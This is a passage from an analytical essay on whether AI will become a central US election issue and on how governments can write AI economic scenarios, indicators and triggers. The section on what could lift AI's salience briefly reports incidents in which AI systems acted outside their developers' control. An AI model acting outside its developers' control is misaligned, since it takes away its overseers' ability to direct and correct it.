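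*Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, used a similar method to study imports from China and elections from 2000 to 2016. Places whose industries faced more Chinese competition moved towards Republican presidential candidates and became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress. Moderate Democrats lost ground to conservative Republicans in exposed counties with a white majority, and to liberal Democrats in exposed counties where minorities were the majority. In a separate note, the same economists calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if Chinese imports had grown half as fast.

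Both calculations can be right, because Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, and by about 78,000 votes altogether, a margin small enough for many different factors to have changed the result. The studies are good evidence that lost jobs change some votes, but much weaker evidence that robots or imports explain why nearly 63 million Americans voted for Trump.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job may not show whether robots affected them, since someone who lost a factory job and now drives a taxi would seem unaffected. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs a similar person would probably have held before the robots came, and measured exposure by combining how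 easily machines could do those jobs with how fast the country was installing robots. People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after controlling for their views on immigrants and their cultural conservatism.

The parties that gained these votes campaigned on immigration, trade and national identity, and hardly any campaigned against robots. Trump offered tariffs and a border wall. Nicole Wu found a likely reason in *Misattributed Blame?* (2022). In a 2016 national survey, American workers whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and to want restrictions on immigration. They may have blamed foreigners for the effects of automation.

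If AI follows this precedent, it could cost many people their jobs and decide elections, yet barely register in polls. But it might not follow it, because voters know AI by name and use it at home, whereas few had ever seen an industrial robot. Politicians have also begun to blame AI openly. By early October 2026, one in five advertisements from Democratic candidates and groups mentioned data centres, according to Lehane, who works for OpenAI and had no reason to exaggerate the number. Robots mostly replaced men in factories, while AI may first replace graduates in offices, and the two groups may not vote the same way after losing their jobs.

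### The election of 1896

The monetary system was once the central question in American politics. In the late nineteenth century the United States tied the dollar to gold, and the supply of gold grew more slowly than the economy. Milton Friedman estimated that prices fell about 1.7% a year between 1875 and 1896, or roughly 30% in all. This was hard on anyone in debt. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for a dollar a bushel could repay it by selling 1,000 bushels. When wheat fell to 70 cents, he had to sell about 1,430 bushels to repay the same $1,000.

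Many farmers wanted the government to coin silver without limit, at a fixed rate of sixteen ounces of silver to one of gold. On the market an ounce of gold bought about thirty ounces of silver, so mine owners would have rushed to have their silver coined. That would have increased the number of dollars and probably raised prices. The Populists, a farmers' party, won 8.5% of the presidential vote in 1892 with silver in their platform. A banking panic in 1893 started a deep depression. In 1896 the supporters of silver took control of the Democratic convention, rejected the policy of their own president, Grover Cleveland, and nominated William Jennings Bryan. The Republican candidate, William McKinley, defended the gold standard.

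There were no opinion polls in 1896, but the parties plainly took opposite sides on silver, and nearly four-fifths of eligible voters turned out. The issue also split both parties. Republicans who favoured silver walked out of their convention, and Democrats who favoured gold ran their own candidate. McKinley won by 271 electoral votes to 176. Schattschneider thought the farmers' opponents beat them partly by changing the subject, reviving old regional hatreds that divided the western Populists from the southern ones.

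The dispute over silver ended because the farmers got much of what they had wanted by other means, not because people grew bored with it. New mines in South Africa and the Yukon and a better method of extraction increased the supply of gold, and prices began to rise. Congress wrote the gold standard into law in 1900, and Bryan lost again that year.

Silver became the central political question only after two decades of falling prices had hurt a large group of voters, those voters had agreed on one simple remedy, and a major party had adopted it. In late 2026, AI's opponents had a simple remedy, a ban or a pause, but they lacked a comparable group of people who had suffered losses, and neither major party had adopted it.

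### Where the American parties stand

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took more than two dozen House districts and at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including one in Kansas, where the party had last won a Senate race in 1932 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Franzen found no single Democratic mandate on AI in the result, and many Democrats agree. *Welcome to the 2028 Democratic Primary* (The Free Press, 2026) reports that speakers at a party conference in Denver mostly attributed the victory to Trump's failings and to Republicans who stayed at home.

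Democratic politicians want more AI regulation than the Trump administration does, but they disagree about how much. Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, and Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, want to prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence. El-Sayed also proposed a cabinet-level agency for AI. Murphy wants to regulate AI while allowing research to continue. Senators Mark Kelly and Ruben Gallego have focused on jobs and would tax the industry to help people who lose work, as Fakti's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan* reported. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has convened experts on safety testing.

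The Republican split is deeper because it divides the president from people who may want to succeed him. Trump has opposed significant federal oversight and called warnings about AI a hoax. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wants stronger consumer protection and limits on data centres. Vice President JD Vance told European leaders in early 2025 that AI would never replace human beings. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described his attitude as remarkably consistent since then. That description seems generous, because in the week the profile appeared, according to Reuters, Vance warned that robots could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country. He has rich backers in Silicon Valley and hopes to inherit Trump's working-class voters, and he has not yet had to choose between them.

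The industry's closeness to Trump may divide the parties over AI faster than policy does, because a Democrat who knows nothing about AI can easily take a side on favours for billionaires. Franzen cites reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated language that became the White House's voluntary safety accord with AI companies. Then, in November, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, and the board reinstated him after pressure from Trump. Democratic senators used the episode to attack both the company and the president.

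### Why the industry's committees held back

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The AI industry's largest super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and by its own account raised $125 million that year. Its donors included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wanted one national framework for AI, which in practice would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. A rival network, Public First, whose backers included Anthropic, wanted stricter rules.

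The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general election races, according to HR NEWS (2026), which summarised an analysis by The Intercept. About two-fifths of the primary money went into one Democratic contest in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent roughly $8.2 million there opposing Alex Bores, the author of a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him. Bores lost by around four points, but the attacks let him campaign as the candidate the industry feared.

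Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much people hated data centres. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the Leading the Future committee received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff objected, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted donating.

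These explanations don't account for why Public First, whose cause was popular, had spent just $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October. Both networks may have found primaries better value, since fewer people vote in them and each advertisement reaches a larger share of those who do. Some smaller groups that favour regulation joined late in the campaign. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending in October, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

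The content of the advertisements matters more here than total spending. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that Leading the Future and Public First spent money to influence AI policy but mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together tried to make AI itself an issue. If the richer networks do the same in 2028, voters will hear far more about AI, whether or not it has affected their lives.

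### Parties in other countries

Outside the United States, parties have mostly competed over who would do more to attract the AI industry. Politicians can talk about an issue often without dividing anyone if everyone wants the same thing. In South Korea's presidential election of June 2025, for example, the main candidates all promised to make the country an AI power, and the winner, Lee Jae-myung, pledged to invest 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion).

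In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised both binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models and the removal of planning barriers to new data centres. Labour won, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to regulate those models. The delay lost it little support among voters, who were unhappy about other things.

Sweden came closer to a partisan quarrel. In August 2025 its conservative prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in an interview that he used AI tools for a second opinion on policy, and his opponents attacked him for it. Sanders and Schneier pointed out that he had earlier urged the European Union to pause its AI law, which arguably mattered much more but got far less attention abroad. The episode fits Carmines and Stimson's idea of an easy issue, because anyone can have an opinion about a prime minister who asks a chatbot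 for advice.

### What could lift AI, and what could hold it down

Job losses would do the most to make AI the central question. In *The political economy of AI*, an interview with Pethokoukis (2025), the German policy analyst Anton Leicht said that either major job displacement or a harmful incident would let Democrats blame the administration's light regulation and its ties to the industry, and that restrictive policy would probably follow. Part of his forecast has come true. Incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control preceded the autumn's alarm, and Democrats campaigned on the administration's ties to the industry, but large-scale job losses had not occurred by the midterms. The Economist expects AI to change whole industries in 2027 without eliminating jobs on a mass scale that year, according to RMF24's *Te dwa zjawiska zdefiniują 2027 rok*. If so, job losses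 would have less than a year to make AI central before the next presidential election.

Power bills reach more voters than incidents do, and they arrive every month. Warnings from insiders such as Coxon attract attention because the speakers seem to speak against their own interest. Vance has suggested that AI executives serve their own interest when they ask for regulation. He said their requests felt like a "Trojan horse", since large companies can afford rules that would put small competitors out of business. Voters who distrust the industry may find that persuasive too.

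Campaign professionals have acted as if AI matters. The Democrats' House campaign committee uses web pages to signal its preferred messages to outside groups. Shortly before the election, the pages for almost half of the key contests mentioned AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Technology and AI ranked sixth by spending among the subjects of Democratic advertisements, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that an issue can swing elections if a small number of voters care about it intensely. Gun control and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet single-issue voters have swung elections over them. Carson may well be right, but an issue that swings elections in this way can be influential without being central, as guns have been for decades.

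One reason to doubt that AI will become the central question is that the cost of living and corruption far outranked it in 2026. A new war or a recession could push it down further, and so could growing familiarity with AI. Lehane says that regular users trust AI more than other people do, and in his polling 66% of voters supported continued development while 24% wanted a pause. He has an obvious interest in that finding, but voters who rely on a tool at work will plausibly be slower to ban it.

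A subtler objection is that AI may never stand alone as an issue, because it mostly feeds into worries about corruption, lost jobs and electricity bills, as Hashim and colleagues concluded. But in 1896 the question of silver coinage came to stand for farmers' anger at banks, railways and eastern cities. AI could come to stand for other grievances in the same way, and its links to them would then help it become the central question. Much depends on what candidates call the issue. AI will remain part of another issue if they campaign on "affordability" and mention data centres as an example, but it could become the main one if they campaign on "AI" and list bills, jobs and billionaires under it.

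This second outcome is possible by 2028 but unlikely. It would need a candidate who benefits from shifting the debate to AI and voters who already blame AI for losses they have suffered. As a rough guess, there is about a one in ten chance that AI will be the issue voters pick most often in November 2028 when asked to choose only one. Most of that chance comes from the possibility of a sharp rise in unemployment or a disaster that kills people. AI is much more likely, probably more likely than not, to be among the five or six main subjects of the campaign.

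### Forecasts for 2028 and how to check them

Published forecasts are bolder. McGuire, Chaffetz and Lehane all expect AI to lead or dominate the 2028 election. Stokel-Walker thinks it will probably become more central by then, and Reuters says only that it could be decisive. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes a party already turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. None of them gives a probability. Many of these forecasters write about AI for a living or work in the industry, and people tend to overestimate the importance of their own subject.

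AI's share would have to double about every five months for two years to get from 1% in November 2026 to the 29% who chose the cost of living in one summer poll. At that pace it would reach 6% or 7% by the end of 2027. The rise need not be steady, but that figure is a reasonable checkpoint.

Other checkpoints come from the political calendar. France, which has strong unions and its own AI industry, elects a president in April 2027. *AOC vs. Schumer in 2028?* (Swaney, 2026) reports that the Democrats have planned their first two presidential debates for June and July 2027 and will announce the details in January. Many American political committees must publish their half-year accounts by 31 July. The thresholds below are judgements, but anyone can check whether they are met.

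| Date | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2027 | AI is among the three issues French voters choose most often before the presidential election | It is missing from the ten they choose most often |
| 31 July 2027 | AI gets more time in the first two Democratic debates than any subject except living costs | Moderators ask one or two questions about it |
| 31 July 2027 | Industry and pro-regulation committees each report more than $50 million in new donations | Donors on either side have mostly stopped giving |
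| 31 December 2027 | In either house of Congress, at least 80% of each party votes on opposite sides of a major AI bill | Such bills pass with majorities of both parties, or none reaches a vote |
| 31 December 2027 | At least 6% of voters choose AI when pollsters allow one issue | Fewer than 3% do |
| 31 August 2028 | The two presidential nominees promise opposing AI policies and feature them in their convention speeches | Their policies are similar, or AI gets a passing mention |
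| 7 November 2028 | AI leads voters' single choice in most national polls | Another issue leads |

The vote in Congress is the sign to watch most closely, because politicians usually divide before voters do. A bipartisan AI law in 2027 would please anyone who wants regulation, but it would make the forecast less likely to come true, since the nominees would have less to fight about. Even if the results on every row up to the end of 2027 count against the forecast, AI could still become the central question after a shock like that of 2020, which changed the central question in three months.

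## How to write the economic scenarios a government plans for

A contingency plan has to work in a future that nobody can yet describe, whether or not voters come to care about AI. Planners therefore write scenarios, which are short accounts of different futures, each detailed enough to show whether a policy would still work. Scenario writers try to cover the range of possible futures instead of looking for the most likely one, as a forecaster would.

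### From decisions to scenarios

Scenario planning should start with the decisions a ministry faces, because a scenario matters only if it would change what the ministry does. A labour ministry might be deciding how long unemployment benefit should last, and a finance ministry how heavily to rely on taxing wages. Each then asks what could make its choice wrong. For economic policy, four uncertainties matter most: how fast AI's abilities improve, how fast firms adopt it, whether displaced people find new work, and who owns the AI and collects the profits.

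The four uncertainties, with two extremes each, give 16 combinations. Planners discard the ones that make no sense, such as weak AI that replaces most workers, and keep about six that differ as much as possible. They describe each one, with figures for growth, jobs and tax revenue, and then test existing policy against all of them. They first fix any weakness that appears in several scenarios.

### Britain's five scenarios

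The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the most developed set of AI scenarios from a government. The office, which advises British ministers, made its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 set, the office kept the method but separated labour displacement from adoption, so that wide use of AI would not automatically mean lost jobs. The six uncertainties are now capability, distribution (how many companies and countries compete, and who can use their models), security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

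| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Distribution | British economy in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Minimal gain, with job losses in a few sectors |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Modest gain, with heavy layoffs in exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Boom, with stable unemployment |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Recession-level unemployment and little growth |
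| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Very fast growth and even higher unemployment |

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair for an economist, because AI is equally capable in both. In Augmented Growth, firms use AI to produce more with the staff they have, and new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, two American companies control most of the market and British firms replace their staff. People without wages spend less and the profits go abroad, which cancels almost all the growth AI would otherwise bring. Transformation Economy is also the only one of the five scenarios in which the office describes AI as the decisive political issue.

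The office leaves British policy out of the scenarios so that departments can add their own. It suggests three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they run a policy through all five scenarios. In the third, they add a shock to a scenario, such as a failure of safety checks on AI systems.

An official could stress test Britain's contribution-based jobseeker's allowance, which lasts up to six months. It would mostly work in the Augmented Growth scenario. In Slow Burn, displaced people often find work at much lower pay, and the allowance doesn't help anyone working full-time. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, so the allowance would run out for many of the others. An accountant whose allowance had run out but who had £20,000 in savings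 could not claim universal credit, the main means-tested benefit, because its savings limit is £16,000. Income tax receipts would meanwhile be falling.

### Australia, Canada and the Netherlands

Wiltshire and Chang want Australia to do scenario analysis too, but their article starts with policy measures. They list options such as unemployment insurance, faster retraining and a shorter working week, and say that the right response depends on the size of the shock and how it affects workers. A list of options like this needs scenarios beside it. A shorter week, for example, could spread the remaining work among more people if AI greatly raised productivity and left fewer jobs, but it would mean lower pay in a future like Slow Burn, where output barely rises.

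Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a scenario workshop on national security with a think tank, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Security officials working alone could easily miss a slow fall in wages, and economists could miss a cyberattack on the payment system, so there is a good case for Britain's choice to cover both kinds of risk in one set of scenarios.

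In 2015 the Dutch government's planning bureaus took a simpler approach and published two scenarios to 2050, one with economic growth of about 2% a year and one with about 1%. Officials test large infrastructure projects against both. The scenarios have little to do with AI, but they show that a government can plan 35 years ahead. Because there are only two, nobody can default to a middle scenario.

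### What economists expect

Scenarios need numbers, and the best starting point is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on the survey on average. They forecast the US economy as they expected it to develop, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow case, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, at no greater cost.

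Economists gave the slow case a probability of 39%, the moderate case 47% and the rapid case 14%. Their median forecasts for the US were:

| | About 2025 | Expected in 2050 | In 2050 after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |

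In the rapid case, many people leave the workforce, but unemployment barely rises because the official rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. The economists' growth forecast is modest for a world in which machines outdo people at most tasks. The reason they gave most often was that adoption would be slow, as it was with electricity. The AI professionals expected growth of 5.3% and a labour share of 40% in the same case.

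These medians make the economists look more certain than they were. When the researchers combined the economists' probability ranges for the rapid case, the range for participation in 2050 was about 45% to 65%, with roughly a one-in-seven chance that it would be below 45%. Also, only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those who didn't.

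Most of the variance in the survey's forecasts came from uncertainty about what capable AI would do to the economy. Only 5.2% came from disagreement about AI's capabilities, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). This is evidence against the view of the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. The calculation probably understates the role of technology, because the survey's cases describe AI in 2030, and two economists who agree about 2030 may still expect very different machines in 2050. But it is a good reason for a government not to write five scenarios that differ mainly in how capable the AI is.

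Small differences in growth add up over a generation. At 2.5% a year, output after 25 years is about 1.9 times its starting level. At 3.5% it is about 2.4 times, and at 4%, roughly what the expert groups together expect in the rapid case, it is about 2.7 times.

Adding the labour share shows how income would be divided between workers and owners. Suppose output starts at 100, of which workers get 55.5. In the slower case, output grows 2.5% a year and the labour share falls to 50%, so workers get about 93 after 25 years. In the rapid case, output grows 3.5% a year and the labour share falls to 45%, so they get about 106. Workers as a group would earn more in the rapid case, despite their smaller share. But owners' income would rise from 44.5 to about 130, compared with about 93 in the slower case, and people who had left the workforce would get none of the extra wages.

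### The low estimates

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity in 2024. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of work tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate just under a quarter of those within ten years, and that automation would cut the cost of the automated tasks by about 15%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. At that rate, the gain over 25 years would be less than 2%.

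Acemoglu used evidence about earlier and much weaker models, so his first two figures now look low. A ministry can still use his method with its own figures. If AI affected half of all tasks, firms automated half of those and the cost of those automated tasks fell by 30%, the gain would be 7.5% over a decade, ten times his estimate. Seongokryu's *Impact of AI on Science Part 2 Beyond Productivity Debate* reports a more fundamental objection from Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, that the framework leaves out faster scientific progress and better decisions.

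The same article reports a middle estimate by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They study "weak links", the tasks that are hard to automate and so hold back everything else. For example, a hospital with instant diagnoses still needs nurses to turn patients in their beds. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation would make output 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19% higher by 2060.

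### When automated research produces explosive growth

At the other end of the range, growth speeds up without limit. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out the conditions for this. A version with a single field of research shows how it works:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, R grows slowly and the rising difficulty slows growth. If AI does the research, R rises in proportion to A, because better AI amounts to more researchers. The growth rate then becomes c × A^(λ−β), which keeps rising if λ is greater than β.

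Suppose each doubling of the technology doubles the effective number of researchers but makes new ideas one and a half times as hard to find. Research then speeds up by a third with each doubling. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that just under 7. The total never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are. Economists call this a singularity. No real economy could reach infinite output, so the model must stop applying before then. If each doubling made ideas two and a half times as hard to find, every doubling would take longer than the last and there would be no singularity.

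The full model has many sectors, so better software can speed up chip research, and better chips can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. When Davidson and colleagues automated all software research and only 5% of other sectors in a simple simulation, it reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

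That last condition is a big assumption, and the value of λ is also uncertain. Researchers can get in each other's way, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard models for assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If doubling the researchers made progress only 1.4 times as fast, progress in the 48-month example would slow down instead of exploding. The article still describes a technological explosion as probable.

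Explosive technological progress might not lead to explosive economic growth. In their review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research may not transform the economy on its own. Fully automating production, as in the age of AGI that Korinek describes, would raise growth dramatically. The literature on explosive growth discusses rates of around 30% a year, which would multiply output about 700 times over 25 years. A finance ministry can't budget for that, but it can ask which of its rules would fail first if growth reached 10% a year.

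Serious people are studying the possibility. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as co-authors, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the same few people worked on several of these sources. Korinek co-wrote both that paper and the explosive-growth model, and he advised on the British scenarios. Basil Halperin worked on both the model and the survey of economists. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than if they were independent.

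### Dates for AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In July 2026 the median date on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

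Much of the gap comes from definitions. Metaculus uses a fixed set of tests, one of which is to assemble a model car. The institute's AGI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every occupation that is not mainly physical, so a single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay the date by years. The wording of a question can also change the answer a lot. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation.

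People also rely on different evidence. Some extend the recent trend in benchmark results, which leads to early dates, while others look at how long past technologies took to do real work reliably. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. 2050 therefore looks late, though passing tests is easier than doing real work such as running an accounts department.

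A 25-year plan that starts now runs to 2051, so it covers both 2032 and 2050. At least one scenario should include AGI in the early 2030s, and at least one should have no AGI. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, because AI could be transformative without it.

### An investment bust

Investors could lose a lot of money on AI even if the technology works. Two of the British scenarios include a market correction in 2028. In Slow Burn, credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, but Britain avoids a recession and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. In Open Frontier, customers turn to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the leading developers lose much of their value.

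Open Frontier is the harder case for a government because office workers could lose their jobs to cheap AI at the same time as pension funds lose money on AI shares and the treasury collects less tax on investment gains. The dot-com crash is a partial precedent, since the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 while online shopping kept growing.

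Both British versions are probably too mild for a stress test. Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. That is a little over 2% of US national income. If they halved it in a year, their spending would fall by more than 1% of national income, although foreign chip suppliers would bear part of the loss. Households whose investments lost value would then spend less too. A severe version might have two years without growth. That is still milder than the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests for banks, which usually assume a deep recession.

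### Whether to attach probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. It argues that scenarios are for questions too uncertain to settle by collecting more data or calculating odds. Its scenarios also overlap, and the real future could move from one to another, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. Any detailed scenario is also almost certain to be wrong about something.

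If scenarios come without probabilities, officials with a limited budget will still weigh them. Some will treat all five as equally likely, and others will ignore the ones they dislike. A government also needs some idea of the odds to judge whether a plan is worth its cost, as it would with insurance.

A sensible compromise is to assign probabilities to measurable outcomes, such as labour force participation below 55% in 2040, but not to the stories themselves. Officials can also work out how likely a shock must be for a measure to pay for itself.

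Suppose a system for sending money quickly to every household costs $1 billion and, if an economic shock came, would avoid 5% of a $400 billion loss, or $20 billion. The system is worth building if the chance of the shock is above 5%, so an official who puts the chance at 14% and another who puts it at 30% can agree to build it without settling their disagreement.

### Gaps to avoid

When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed advanced AI would arrive and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that health care planners needed to ask how to use such AI, not whether it would exist. But progress slows in the two scenarios it dropped, and economists gave slow progress a 39% chance. A health service that trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read the scans would be short of doctors if the AI wasn't good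 enough. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, does include such a scenario, The Plateau, in which a shortage of data limits progress. AI is already so capable that if it disappoints now, the more likely reason is that firms find it too unreliable, expensive or legally risky to use for much.

A second danger is that busy officials may treat Augmented Growth as the official forecast, because it is the third of five scenarios, has middling AI capability and is the only one with both a boom and stable unemployment.

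The British scenarios also cover too short a period for economic planning. Mass displacement starts in 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, but the main account stops in 2030. The office adds a brief outlook to 2040, but even then a worker who is 25 today will be only 39.

The most surprising gap in the British scenarios is a future in which AI is powerful but firms adopt it slowly. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. Yet most of the surveyed economists expect something close to this missing future, with moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but hardly any extra growth. The office admits that powerful AI and slow adoption could occur together.

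The set below fills these gaps for a 25-year plan in a country like the United States. It has six scenarios, so none is in the middle. The first two rows and the growth and labour-share figures in the fifth follow existing forecasts, mostly those of Karger and colleagues. The participation figure in the fifth row comes from the low end of the economists' range. The other figures are judgements.

| Scenario | Growth in output a year | Output after 25 years (now = 1) | Labour share | Participation |
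|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 1.7% | 1.5 | 52% | 59% |
| Powerful AI, slow adoption | 2.5% | 1.9 | 50% | 58% |
| Investment bust, then cheap AI | none for two years, then 2.5% | 1.8 | 50% | 55% |
| Fast adoption, most displaced people find work | 4% | 2.7 | 50% | 58% |
| Fast adoption, many do not | 3.5% | 2.4 | 40% | 45% |
| Explosive growth | 2.5% for ten years, then 10% | 5.3 | 30% | 40% |

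A country that imports most of its AI should run each row twice, once with the profits staying at home and once with them going abroad. Officials also need to update the figures often. Britain's first set dates from 2023, but the office did not publish it until April 2025, by which time AI had changed a great deal.

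## How to choose indicators and triggers

Once a government has written its scenarios, it has to find out which one is happening while there is still time to act. The unemployment rate is a poor guide, though most people would check it first. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected US unemployment of 5% to 6% in 2030 in every AI scenario, as Morningstar reported. *Productivity and Employment*, an article on the economics commentary site Money and Banking, notes that labour force participation also differs little between scenarios over five years, but that the labour share falls several points further by 2030 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

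Small effects would be even harder to detect. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic's research institute, modelled a modest scenario in which AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. The US rate moved that much between October and November 2026.

Some measures of adoption differ more between scenarios. One is the share of working hours in which people use AI, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put at between 1.3% and 5.4% in late 2024. Experts expect about 18% by 2030, according to Money and Banking. This measure can distinguish fast from slow adoption, but it can't show whether those users will keep their jobs.

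### Unemployment and employment

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4%, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). One reason is that the labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier, as IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reported. If those people had stayed in it and been unemployed, the rate would have been about 4.6%. Economists mostly attribute the smaller labour force to retirement and tighter immigration, but office workers who lost their jobs to AI would also lower the rate if they stopped looking for work.

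The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better measure than the unemployment rate. Someone who gives up looking still counts as out of work, and the age limits exclude most students and pensioners. Both figures come from the same monthly survey.

Monthly job counts are too noisy for a trigger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that employers added 60,000 jobs in September 2026, then cut the estimate to 3,000. A trigger set to activate below 50,000 would have stayed off at the first estimate and activated after the revision. The right threshold also changes. The US now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. A threshold that made sense in 2024 would now give a false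 alarm almost every month.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a fixed group of firms and ranked their occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

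Firms created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose about 6%, so there was no mass displacement.

Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. The gap is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks after controlling for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown causation.

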